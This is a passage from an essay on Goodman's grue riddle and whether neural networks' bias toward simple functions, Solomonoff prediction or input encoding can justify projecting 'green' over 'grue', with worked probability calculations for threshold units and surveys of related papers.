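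Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, applies this idea to grue. He treats a regularity as a yes/no test that a computer can run on the data so far. It is a theorem that if the test has come out "yes" n times in a row, the probability of a "no" next time tends to zero as n grows, and the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite. Müller notes that the theorem also covers grue-like tests. For example, one test asks whether the latest digit is 1. Another asks the same thing up to step N, and from then on asks whether the latest digit is 0. If every digit up to step N is 1, both tests come out "yes" every time up to that point. Müller answers that the theorem is only about the long run, and that convergence is faster for the plain test because it is simpler.

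That answer assumes what the riddle puts in doubt. At step N + 1 exactly one of the two tests must fail, so their chances of continuing add up to 1. The theorem doesn't determine which test is likely to fail, because it requires only that the total be finite, and one probable failure adds at most 1. Only the assumption that the plain test has the shorter program settles which is likely to fail, and on a suitably modified machine the plain test has the longer program.

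The same paper also shows that after n ones in a row, Solomonoff's method gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. For most n this is roughly 1/n, so a switch generally becomes less likely as the run gets longer. But the probability is much larger when n has a short description. A machine built around grue has T, an arbitrary date to an English speaker, among its basic parts, so on that machine the method can give a switch at T a much higher probability than a switch at most other times.

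Müller accepts the general conclusion. He cites Goodman's riddle and writes that no universal machine is the correct one. He therefore limits his theory to predictions that eventually come out the same on every machine, which do not include the colour of the next emerald.

### Why a network cannot use this reply

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for a string means trying candidates, but some run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those that do in advance. People usually approximate the method instead, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time.

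In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this response is incompatible with the appeal to convergence. He uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a binary sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. A different computable predictor may give the same sequence a positive probability. The condition for convergence then fails, and a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that the two predictors have a positive probability of moving toward maximal disagreement as they receive the same data.

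For example, compare a predictor that treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin with one that assigns probability 1 to an endless run of zeros. After a billion zeros, the first still gives the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being 1, and more data will never make their predictions converge. One could admit only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible, but then all of them would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff prediction was supposed to avoid.

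A defender has to choose between the uncomputable method, which converges but which nobody can use, and usable, computable versions that may always depend on the choice of language. A network is computable because it only multiplies, adds and applies fixed operations, all to limited precision. Nothing therefore guarantees that its dependence on language will disappear.

Two small networks with seven yes/no inputs can also disagree about an unseen case, just as the two communities do about the first emerald after T. Even if both networks give every one of the 2¹²⁸ functions some positive probability, they can give opposite answers for the last unseen input combination. They are guaranteed to agree only once they have seen all 128 combinations, when there is nothing left to predict.

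Some researchers describe networks as approximating Solomonoff prediction. *Solomonoff induction* objects that this description fits any computable method, because one can always design a universal machine and a time limit under which the method counts as an approximation. The description would therefore also fit a learner that always projects grue.

### Does Solomonoff prediction justify Occam's razor?

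Solomonoff prediction might still support the argument in another way. It favours short programs, and it provably succeeds on every computable pattern in the long run. If it succeeds because it favours short programs, that would mathematically justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that we cannot infer this, and he restates his case in the 2026 chapter *Solomonoff induction*.

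His point is easiest to see if we think of the method as a weighted average of many predictors. Suppose we penalize a predictor by log₂(1/p) bits for each digit, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that came up. If a predictor has weight w, the average gives any sequence at least w times the probability that this predictor gives it. The average's total penalty therefore never exceeds that predictor's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence.

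In the emerald example, speakers of the first language give green a weight of 1/2 and grue a weight of 1/32. They lose at most 1 bit if emeralds are green and at most 5 bits if emeralds are grue. For speakers of the second language, the limits are reversed. Both communities have the same kind of guarantee, which requires every hypothesis to have positive weight but doesn't require shorter hypotheses to have more.

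The 2026 chapter adds that one can define the same class of predictors without the coin-tossing that gives shorter programs more weight. This definition removes the interpretation in terms of length but keeps the guarantee. Sterkenburg argues that the theory's real assumption is effectiveness, meaning roughly that a computable process produces the data. This may be a reasonable assumption about the world, but it does not help with emeralds, since a computer can generate both a sequence that switches colour at T and one that never switches.

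### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call Müller's doctored machine unnatural. If we had a principled way to give such machines little weight, we could average over all universal machines and get a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

Müller tried to find one. He noticed that the doctored machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the doctored one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. He therefore defined a random walk among universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit and then behaves like some machine, often a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. (If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit.) If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, machines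 that are hard to imitate would rarely come up, and the frequencies could serve as the weights.

Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal machines. There are endless chains of machines in which each almost always turns into the next, so the walk can move along a chain and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

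Stable frequencies do exist for some smaller sets of machines. But whenever one set has them, so does another in which the machines' outputs have been systematically exchanged for one another. Müller interprets the exchange as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that any other attempt to remove machine dependence will leave at least this ambiguity. This ambiguity is enough to produce Goodman's riddle. One such exchange leaves a sequence of colours unchanged up to T and swaps green and blue from then on, which turns "always green" into "always grue".

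Aaronson is more hopeful. He separates the fixed overhead of a vocabulary from the rate at which hypotheses get longer as learning problems grow. Someone without a word for green might need hypotheses ten times as long, or only a few bits longer if the language lets them define the word once and reuse it. In either case, the choice of words does not turn slow growth into exponential growth. A less expressive language, such as one without "all" and "some", may need vastly longer hypotheses, but Aaronson sees this as an objective deficiency, not an arbitrary choice of words. He calls grue a "small-n effect" that fades as learning problems become more complicated.

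This is a good reason not to worry that an odd vocabulary will make a large subject unlearnable. But the riddle is a small-n problem. It compares two short hypotheses that disagree from a single date onward, and an overhead of four bits is enough to change which one is shorter. Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. It could matter just as much for deciding whether "keep your promises" extends to the dead, where the rival rules are also short and fit all the examples.

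### Do networks prefer short programs at all?

A defender might give up on a neutral language and use an ordinary one such as Python. Perhaps networks favour functions with short programs in ordinary languages, and that is enough to make the preference interesting.

The claim that deep networks are biased toward functions with short descriptions has content only if the choice of language doesn't depend on the network. Otherwise, we could pick a code that gives the network's likeliest functions the shortest codewords, and the network would be biased toward short descriptions whatever those functions were.

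Parity is a good test. The function takes a row of ones and zeros and returns whether the number of ones is odd. A short program can compute it for any number of inputs, because it only needs to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. But flipping any single input changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied very wide ReLU networks with random weights and n binary inputs. They asked how many inputs one has to flip to change a network's answer:

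- If one picks the best inputs to flip, the average number is at least √(n/(2π ln n)), or about 5 when n is 1,000.
- If one flips inputs at random, the average number grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3.

For a function drawn at random from all possible functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two. The networks differ because the sign of their final sum determines the answer, and a single flip changes that sum by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, so it usually takes many flips to push the sum across zero.

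Flipping any one input bit changes parity's output, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that parity's probability is exponentially small in n. More generally, they state that not all functions with a short program or a highly compressible table of outputs are likely to appear. This is compatible with the bound of Dingle, Camargo and Louis, which allows simple functions to be rare.

### What networks favour instead

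*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact result for the perceptron, the simplest kind of network, which is a single unit that answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Entropy here measures how evenly a function divides its inputs between "yes" and "no". It is zero for a function that always gives the same answer and highest for an even split.

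If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size and whatever the other weights are, then the number of inputs that get a "yes" is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. This is because, for any given sizes of the weights, the 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely and each produces a different number of "yes" answers.

For a perceptron with seven binary inputs and random weights, each of the 128 possible counts of "yes" outputs has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never outputs "yes", so it gets the full 1/128. Seven of the functions that a perceptron can compute output "yes" exactly once, so each gets 1/896 on average. Far more functions share each count near the middle, so their average probability is much lower. Adding layers of ReLU units strengthens the bias toward lopsided, or low-entropy, functions, at least in the limit of infinite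 width. Mingard and colleagues found a further bias among perceptron functions with the same count, in some cases clearly toward low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Unlike the bias toward low entropy, this one depended on the distribution from which they drew the weights.

A function can have a short program without having low entropy. Parity is again an example, since a short program computes it, but it outputs "yes" for exactly half of its inputs, so its entropy is as high as possible.

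Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, also have trouble learning parity. Researchers have constructed transformers that compute it, but ordinary training does not find them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all possible input strings. For strings of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) and 1 for a function that copies its first bit.

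There is a proof that a transformer whose answer is sensitive to many parts of its input must also be sensitive to its own weights. Suppose a sufficiently wide transformer computes a function with answers +1 and −1, and all its weights are nudged slightly in a random direction. However small the nudge, if the input is long enough, the average squared change in the output is at least about the function's average sensitivity (the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone) divided by the input length n. This ratio is 1 for parity, but for majority it falls toward zero as n grows. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, and nearby settings usually compute something much less sensitive.

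Such isolated settings contribute very little to P(f). *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also describes the result as a small volume of parameter space. It notes a related finding by Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) that, for functions whose inputs are not yes/no values, lower sensitivity goes with solutions that change less when the weights change.

Transformers learn parity well when only a few of the inputs count, which suggests that the obstacle is sensitivity and not the idea of odd and even. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, easily learn parity over all the inputs and extend it to longer ones. The program is the same length in every case, so its length cannot explain why parity is hard for some networks and not for others.

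### Measures that agree on average

The choice of complexity measure can matter, even though the measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried broadly agree. The following four functions of 1,001 yes/no inputs show how. The last column gives the smallest number of inputs that must be flipped to change the answer, averaged over all combinations of inputs.

| Function | Shortest ordinary program | Share of "yes" answers | Average sensitivity | Flips needed |
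|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | a few lines | half | 1,001 | 1 |
| Copy the first input | a few lines | half | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | a few lines | half | about 25 | about 13 |
| "Yes" only to one string of 1,001 random digits | a few lines plus the string | almost none | almost 0 | about 500 |

The function that recognizes one random string needs the longest program of the four, because the program has to contain the whole string, but it is the simplest by every other measure in the table. Even two measures based on flipping inputs can disagree. Copying the first input is simpler than majority by average sensitivity, but more complex by the number of flips needed to change the output.

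These conflicts hardly affect a correlation over a large sample of functions. Almost all functions are complex and constant functions are simple by any measure, so a sample that includes both extremes will show a strong correlation even if the measures rank the simple functions in quite different orders. But the rivals in a dispute about projection are usually all simple, and agreement across the full range of complexity is too coarse to settle which of them is simpler. Green and grue differ by four bits in the example above, whereas the complexity of a function on seven inputs can range over more than a hundred.

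For emeralds, the preference for low entropy and low sensitivity gives the answer most people want. Suppose a network receives the date as a row of binary digits and has to answer "green" or "blue". The function that answers "green" on every date has zero entropy and zero sensitivity, and the one that switches at T has more of both. This comparison doesn't require a choice of programming language, which is an advantage over program length. But sensitivity counts flips of particular input digits, and entropy counts particular answers, so the result depends on someone's choice to describe the stones by calendar date and to label the answers "green" and "blue" instead of "grue" and "bleen".

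## What happens when the inputs are described differently

A defender of the argument from networks' bias can give up program length, entropy and sensitivity, and rely only on P(f), the share of weight settings that compute f. Even if P(f) is higher for green than for grue, this preference may depend on how the inputs are described as well as on the network, because the network receives numbers that somebody has chosen to describe emeralds. A critic can therefore apply Goodman's method to the inputs, looking for an unusual description under which grue has the higher P(f).

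### One unit, two colours and a date

A single threshold unit is enough to show the problem. It receives two numbers for each stone. The number c is +1 if the stone is green and −1 if it is blue, and t is −1 before T and +1 from T on. The unit answers "yes" if

w₀ + w₁c + w₂t > 0

and "no" otherwise. Draw the three weights independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Then discard every setting that gets the training data wrong, where the data say "yes" to green stones before T and "no" to blue stones before T. What do the remaining settings answer from T on?

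Before T, t is −1, so fitting the data requires w₀ + w₁ − w₂ > 0 and w₀ − w₁ − w₂ < 0, which together mean w₁ > |w₀ − w₂|. The quantities w₁ and (w₀ − w₂)/√2 are independent standard normals, so the point in the plane with these coordinates is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition holds when the point falls within a wedge of 2 arctan(1/√2), or about 70.5 degrees out of 360, so its probability is about 0.196.

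To follow green after T, the unit must also satisfy w₁ > |w₀ + w₂|. The larger of |w₀ − w₂| and |w₀ + w₂| is always |w₀| + |w₂|, so both conditions hold exactly when w₁ > |w₀| + |w₂|. This region is an infinite square pyramid with its tip at the origin, and it contains a fraction arcsin(1/3)/π ≈ 0.108 of all directions. A unit that fits the data therefore follows green after T with probability 0.108/0.196 ≈ 0.55.

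The unit never follows grue, because it would have to output "yes" for blue stones and "no" for green ones after T. That requires a negative w₁, and the training data force w₁ to be positive. In the remaining cases, the unit gives the same output for both colours after T. Reversing the signs of w₀ and w₂ turns "yes to both" into "no to both" without affecting the fit to the data, so each outcome has a probability of about 0.22.

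The calculation favours green without mentioning simplicity, which seems to support the defender, but the result depends on how the inputs are described. Suppose a grue speaker sets up the same unit but replaces c with g, which is +1 for grue stones and −1 for bleen ones, and leaves t unchanged. Before T, g equals c, so the training data are the same numbers with the same answers. The same derivation then goes through with g in place of c, and the unit follows grue with probability 0.55 and never follows green.

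The preference is weaker in a network with hidden units, which can represent both rules, but it doesn't go away. A single unit gives one of the rules a probability of zero only because it cannot represent it. Mingard and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ⁻¹ ReLU units can express every function of n yes/no inputs, so two hidden units are enough here. When the hidden layer is very wide and all the weights are standard normal, the outputs for the four kinds of stone follow a joint normal distribution with known correlations, so the probabilities can be computed numerically. Given c and t, a network that fits the data follows green with a probability of about 0.38 and grue with a probability of about 0.04. Given g and t, the two probabilities are swapped.

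The reversal holds for any architecture, and we can see it without calculation, because P(f) assigns probabilities to functions from numbers to numbers. The defender was right that how often a network copies its first input is a fact about the network, but whether copying that input amounts to projecting green or grue depends on what the input stands for.

### Which redescriptions make no difference

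Some changes of description don't have this effect. Rotating the inputs of an ordinary fully connected network replaces them with coordinates along turned axes. Rotating the first layer's weights in the same way then restores every unit's sum. Independent normal weights with equal spread are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated weights have the same distribution as the original ones, and P(f) doesn't change. Reordering the inputs doesn't change P(f) either, for the same reason.

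*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) defines the corresponding property for training. A learner is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to all the training inputs and the test input leaves its prediction unchanged. If the learner has random elements, the distribution of its predictions must stay the same. Ng lists networks trained by gradient descent as an example, provided their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

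The optimizer also affects which redescriptions of the inputs leave a fully connected network's predictions unchanged (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020, *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*). With stochastic gradient descent and normally distributed initial weights, rotations and reflections leave them unchanged. With Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, only reordering the inputs and reversing their signs do. With Newton's method, started from all zeros, every invertible linear change of coordinates does, but hardly anyone trains large networks that way.

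Grue is not on any of these lists. The four kinds of stone can be drawn as the corners of a square, with colour on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. Switching from c to g leaves the two bottom corners in place and swaps the two top ones. Green stones before T and green stones after T, which shared a side of the square, are now at opposite ends of a diagonal. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so the switch is neither. It isn't a linear change of coordinates either, because g equals −ct, which multiplies the two old inputs together.

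The switch becomes harmless in only one encoding, called one-hot encoding. Each of the four kinds of stone has its own input, which is 1 for stones of that kind and 0 for all others. Swapping green and blue after T then only reorders two inputs, which makes no difference to the network. But with this encoding, the network is no more biased toward green than toward grue.

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove a general theorem of this kind. Suppose that applying a transformation to both the training data and a new input never changes the learner's rating of that input. If the transformation also leaves the training data unchanged, the learner must give any new input and its transformed version the same rating. In the emerald case, the transformation swaps green and blue stones after T, and the training data contain no stones from after T.

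Their own example concerns two-letter words. A person who learns that AA and GG are good and that AG and LM are bad will immediately judge YY good and YZ bad, without having seen a Y or a Z before. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched ones, and then tested them on words containing Y and Z. They described each letter by 26 numbers, in three different ways:

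- In the one-hot encoding, each letter had a single 1 in a position of its own.
- In a second encoding, the letters were randomly chosen directions, all at right angles to one another.
- In a third, each letter had three 1s in randomly chosen positions, so that letters could share some of them.

They repeated the experiment 40 times for each combination. Under the first two encodings the networks showed no sign of extending the rule to the new letters. Under the third they rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though not perfectly. The words, the rule and the architectures were the same throughout, so the encoding decided whether the networks projected the rule. The third encoding presumably helped because Y and Z usually shared some of their 1s with letters in the training words, which gave the networks something to carry over. (The team used Adam, for which the theory doesn't cover the second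 encoding, but the networks failed there anyway.)

A network's indifference to redescription can also be a disadvantage. Ng proved that the number of examples any rotationally invariant learner needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even when only one input matters. He also compared two versions of a simple statistical classifier, only one of them rotationally invariant, on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, of which one was relevant. As irrelevant inputs were added, the invariant version's error approached that of guessing, while the other's stayed low. Li and colleagues found a larger gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. On one task, the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number. Convolutional networks do better because they rely on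 how someone has ordered the pixels. A bias unaffected by any redescription, including the swap of green and blue after T, could not favor green over grue.

### Networks trained on scrambled inputs

The most direct way to test how much encoding matters in practice is to scramble the inputs of large networks and see whether they still learn. Han, Saria and colleagues did this for text, images and speech in *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026). For text, they passed the numerical codes for word fragments through a randomly chosen nonlinear transformation before the model received them. The transformation was invertible, so it destroyed no information, and they did not train it along with the model.

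They then measured how the error on held-out data falls as models and datasets grow. The usual formula for this is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and E the error that no amount of either can remove. The exponents α and β, which set how quickly the error falls, hardly changed. Transformations that destroyed information did change the results.

This is evidence against the idea that a network can learn only from inputs that suit human perception. It is less relevant to grue, because the held-out data came from the same collections as the training data and so included nothing like a stone from after T. A network that received g and t could learn to pick out green stones perfectly well if it had plenty of examples from both sides of T. The transformations were also smooth, whereas the switch from green to grue is abrupt. The proof that β stays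 the same uses a learner that first undoes the transformation and then proceeds as before. It shows that some learner can do equally well on scrambled data, but not that a network which hasn't been given the inverse will extend the same rule to new kinds of case. The experiment with letters is closer to Goodman's riddle because it tests networks on inputs that their training did not cover.

### What "random weights" leaves open

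Besides the encoding, someone has to choose the distribution from which random weights are drawn, and the two choices are connected. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows the connection in a scheme for hiding data from the server that trains on them. The owner of the data multiplies every input by a secret invertible matrix R and the first layer's weights by its inverse, so each first-layer unit computes the same sum as before. We can therefore cancel any invertible linear change in the inputs by changing the weights, but unless R is a rotation or reflection, the new weights no longer have the standard distribution.

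The table below shows how much the description of the inputs matters for a threshold unit. In every row, the weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The columns give the probability of each possible continuation after T, given that the unit fits the data from before T.

| Inputs | Follows green | Follows grue | "Yes" to both colours | "No" to both colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
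| Colour ±1, time ±1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Colour ±1, time ±3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Colour 1 or 0, time 1 or 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| One input for each kind of stone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grue/bleen ±1, time ±1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The top three rows describe the stones by the same two features and differ only in the numbers used to encode those features. Writing the time as ±3 has the same effect as keeping it at ±1 and tripling the spread of its weight. Writing "blue" and "before T" as 0 instead of −1 lowers the probability of following green from 0.55 to 0.38.

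Mingard and colleagues report a more drastic case, in which the bias toward lopsided functions vanishes. They proved that "yes" counts are spread evenly for a single unit without the constant w₀, but this result relies on inputs of zeros and ones. When the inputs are −1 and +1, exactly half of them always get a "yes", because reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the sum. Adding layers quickly restores the bias, and the team regard the exception as a peculiarity of the single unit, which seems fair. Deep networks are less sensitive to such choices, but the choices can still affect them, as the tanh networks with larger weights showed.

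Probability theory has a puzzle of the same form. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If we choose its distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, and if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each method draws uniformly, but over a different quantity. The phrase "a network with random weights" is incomplete in the same way until we specify which quantities to draw and from what distribution.

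The comparison isn't perfect, because engineers draw weights in particular ways, so any procedure they use has a definite P(f). But they cannot claim that their procedure is neutral. The usual distributions became standard largely because networks initialized from them trained well, and a record of past success is close to what Goodman meant by entrenchment.

E. T. Jaynes proposed a solution to Bertrand's puzzle in 1973. The circle's size and position aren't given in the question, so the answer should not depend on them, and only the method that gives 1/2 meets this requirement. For networks, we could similarly require a distribution that gives the same result under every redescription of the inputs. But if the redescriptions include the switch between colour and grue, green and grue must get equal probability. Excluding that switch requires a reason, and the obvious one is that grue is an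 unnatural way to describe a stone.

### Do instruments settle the encoding?

The best reply is that our choice of words doesn't determine the encoding. Cameras and eyes responded to light in particular ways before anyone thought of a hypothesis about emeralds. If sensors fix the inputs, then P(f) is definite and the grue speaker's version of the network is a fiction, because no sensor supplies g.

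Peter Gärdenfors developed a related idea in 1990. He held that people represent things in conceptual spaces, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning that anything between two things that have the property has it too. Green is convex because any shade between two greens is green. In a space of hue and time, grue is not convex, because a turquoise stone lies halfway between a green stone well before T and a blue stone well after it, and the turquoise stone is not grue. But grue is convex in a space with grue as one of its dimensions, so the proposal depends on which dimensions are the right ones.

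Scorzato tries to remove this dependence by applying convexity only to direct measurements. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a margin of error without gaps. A thermometer can read 20 degrees give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone measures a green stone at almost exactly T, with a small uncertainty in both the colour and the time. The result is one small box in terms of colour and time, but two separate boxes in terms of grue and time, because the stone is grue if the measurement happened just before T and bleen if it happened just after. According to Scorzato, this shows that the person measured colour and time directly and derived grue from them.

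He then uses this to define complexity. A scientific model must list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable, and its complexity is the length of its shortest formulation that keeps the same measurements at the same precision. This rules out rewriting a whole theory as Ξ = 0, since in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a margin of error that has no gaps.

Scorzato argues that people are free to decide what counts as basic in logic but not what they can measure. He is answering the objection that someone might build a device that detects grue directly. A grue detector made with known physics would be less precise around T than a colour meter and a clock. An equally precise one would need new physical laws and at least one new measurable quantity, which would make the grue theory longer. He adds that under Goodman's original definition, whether a stone is grue depends on when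 someone first examined it, so long after T nobody can tell whether a green stone is grue unless somebody kept a record.

This answer is better than any appeal to vocabulary, because anyone who projects grue while keeping the rest of physics has to explain how light, pigments and detectors work together to produce the change. But the answer takes the behaviour of the instruments for granted. A meter might have shown the letter G for every green stone so far, and every one of those stones was also grue. Saying that the meter detects green rather than grue is therefore a prediction about what it will show after T. Opening it and finding no clock inside doesn't help, because a filter that has let through green light until now has also let through light that was green before T, and we would still have to predict what it will let through afterwards. Dorst's objection to entrenchment had this form,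 with past speakers in place of the meter.

Evolution also cannot explain why green things, but not grue things, strike people as similar. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives the familiar evolutionary explanation that recognizing green things was useful to our ancestors, while recognizing grue things was not. But our ancestors all lived before T, so every green leaf they picked out was also grue, and recognizing grue things would have been just as useful to them.

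Scorzato doesn't claim to have closed this gap. He regards the demand for a reason to expect future success as a return to Hume's problem, which he thinks nobody can solve, and he offers his rule as an account of how scientists in fact choose between theories. He also calls the line between direct and derived measurements "largely conventional". That may be acceptable for his purpose, but it is not enough for the argument from networks' bias, which is supposed to give a reason for projecting green. Appealing to instruments doesn't solve the riddle, but shifting it from words to devices is progress, because there are far fewer workable devices than definable words.

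Instruments also leave part of the encoding open. A colour meter, for example, doesn't determine whether an engineer writes blue as 0 or −1. Convex margins of error rule out the bottom row of the table, but they don't determine which of the top three to use, since all three describe stones by colour and time. Green beats grue in all three, but the unit will probably follow green in only some of them.

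For moral rules, the choice of inputs can settle the dispute before training starts. A network that receives no date cannot distinguish green from grue, so it will treat green stones the same way before and after T. If the description of a promise leaves out whether the person who received it is still alive, a network that learns "keep your promises" from promises made to the living will also apply it to promises made to the dead. If the description includes that fact, the network may or may not extend the rule. Somebody has to decide whether to include it, and no instrument detects which facts are morally relevant. Language models receive descriptions in human words, so their inputs already reflect people's choices about what to mention.

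## Why different architectures agree

The argument from networks' bias starts from the premise that many kinds of networks are biased toward simple functions. How strongly this agreement supports the argument depends on why the networks share the bias.

Suppose ten witnesses pick out the same suspect, and each is three times as likely to do so if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. Their agreement multiplies the odds of guilt by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if they chose independently, but only by three if nine of them repeated the first. Networks with different architectures might agree because assembling anything from simple parts tends to give simple results, because engineers build them from the same parts, or because researchers tried many designs and kept the ones that worked. All three explanations could be true.

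### Simple parts and simple wholes

Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* illustrates the mathematical tendency with a puzzle about moods. Whether you are happy or sad depends on the moods of Alice and Bob, whose moods depend on those of Carol and Dan. A rule that turns two moods into one must give a result for each of four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. You, Alice and Bob are each assigned one at random. There are 16³ = 4,096 possible assignments, but your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's in only 16 ways. The probability that you are happy whatever Carol and Dan feel is 17 per cent, while the probability that you copy Carol and ignore Dan is only 4 per cent. If all 16 ways were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 6 per cent.

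This happens because information is lost between layers. A quarter of the time, two different combinations of moods in Carol and Dan put Alice and Bob into the same pair of moods, so your rule can't distinguish the two combinations. Each added layer creates more chances for such mergers, and no later layer can undo them. Fink calculated the exact probabilities for any number of inputs and layers. As the machine gets deeper, complex functions become exponentially less likely than simple ones, until the two constant functions eventually displace all others. Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible rules produces a simplicity bias almost everywhere.

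For emeralds, this bias does not favour green over grue. Fink's machine can take a stone's colour and the date as inputs instead of Carol's and Dan's moods. Of the combinations of rules that then output "yes" for green stones and "no" for blue ones before T, 22 per cent follow green from T on, another 22 per cent follow grue, and the rest give both colours the same output. The shares for green and grue stay equal with extra layers, because a function's probability in this machine depends only on how many input combinations get a "yes", and green and grue each give a "yes" for two of the four kinds of stone.

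The tendency also has exceptions. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) calculates what very wide random machines compute as their depth grows without limit. ReLU networks end up computing only constant functions, because each layer makes the internal signals for different inputs more alike. In networks of sign units, which output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their summed input, these signals drift apart, as in the chaotic tanh networks. Every function then becomes equally likely, provided that one of the inputs is a constant. Circuits made only of AND gates, or only of OR gates, settle on a single function, while suitably prepared circuits of majority gates compute all functions with equal probability.

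Mozeika and colleagues also proved that a very wide network that reuses the same random weights in every layer computes the same distribution of functions as one with new random weights in each layer. These two architectures agree for a reason unrelated to emeralds or anything else in the world.

Building a function at random is not the same as choosing one at random, as Berchenko (2024) emphasizes in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*. Consider large random formulas made of AND and OR gates, whose inputs are yes/no variables or their negations. The probability that such a formula computes a particular function f is at least

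¼ × (1/(8n))^L

where n is the number of variables and L is the number of gates in the smallest formula for f. Berchenko uses this older result to analyse a deliberately naive learner, which builds random formulas until one fits all the training examples. If L is small, the learner needs relatively few attempts, so it has few chances to hit on a bad formula that fits by luck. A formula that agrees with f on barely more than half of all inputs will fit s random examples with a probability of little more than 2⁻ˢ. When s is large enough compared with L log n, the learner almost certainly finds a formula that does better than chance on new inputs.

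Berchenko calls simplicity bias universal, but adds that different ways of building functions produce different probabilities. Here, a "simple" function is one that needs few AND and OR gates. If the variables are colour and date, expressing green takes no gates and expressing grue (green and before T, or blue and from T on) takes three. The counts are reversed if the variables are grue and date.

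*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with ordinary continuous weights. The network has D layers of W units, and its weights are picked at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. If a smaller ReLU network with d layers of w units can compute the target, the large one will, with high probability, be wrong on at most a fraction of about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in so many ways that settings which compute the target far outnumber those that fit the examples by luck. Simplicity here means the size of the smallest ReLU network that computes the target, so the guarantee is for functions that small ReLU networks can compute.

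Two networks that both favour simple functions may do so for different reasons. According to Berchenko, a very wide layer adds up so many random contributions that the result is a smooth function. In a narrow but very deep ReLU network without bias terms, every unit in some layer eventually outputs zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. The smooth function and the constant one both score as simple, even though they are different functions.

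The mathematics therefore explains why many kinds of network favour functions that are easy to build from their own parts, but not why networks with different parts should favour the same functions. If they favoured different functions, they would be like communities that each find their own vocabulary simplest.

### The parts that networks have in common

Most modern networks do have similar parts. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested how much each part contributes. They gave networks random weights and two numerical inputs, and recorded the output at every point of a 64 × 64 grid, which let them view each function as a grey picture. They then measured its complexity in three ways:

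- by frequency, after breaking the picture down into waves (a smooth picture needs mostly slow ones)
- by order, after breaking it down into polynomials of increasing degree
- by compressibility, using a Lempel-Ziv algorithm

The three measures agreed closely with one another, but the architectures differed a great deal.

| Part | What it does | Effect on random networks |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
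| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output | Lowers complexity |
| Layer normalization | Rescales a layer's signals to a standard mean and spread | Lowers complexity and removes the effect of weight size |
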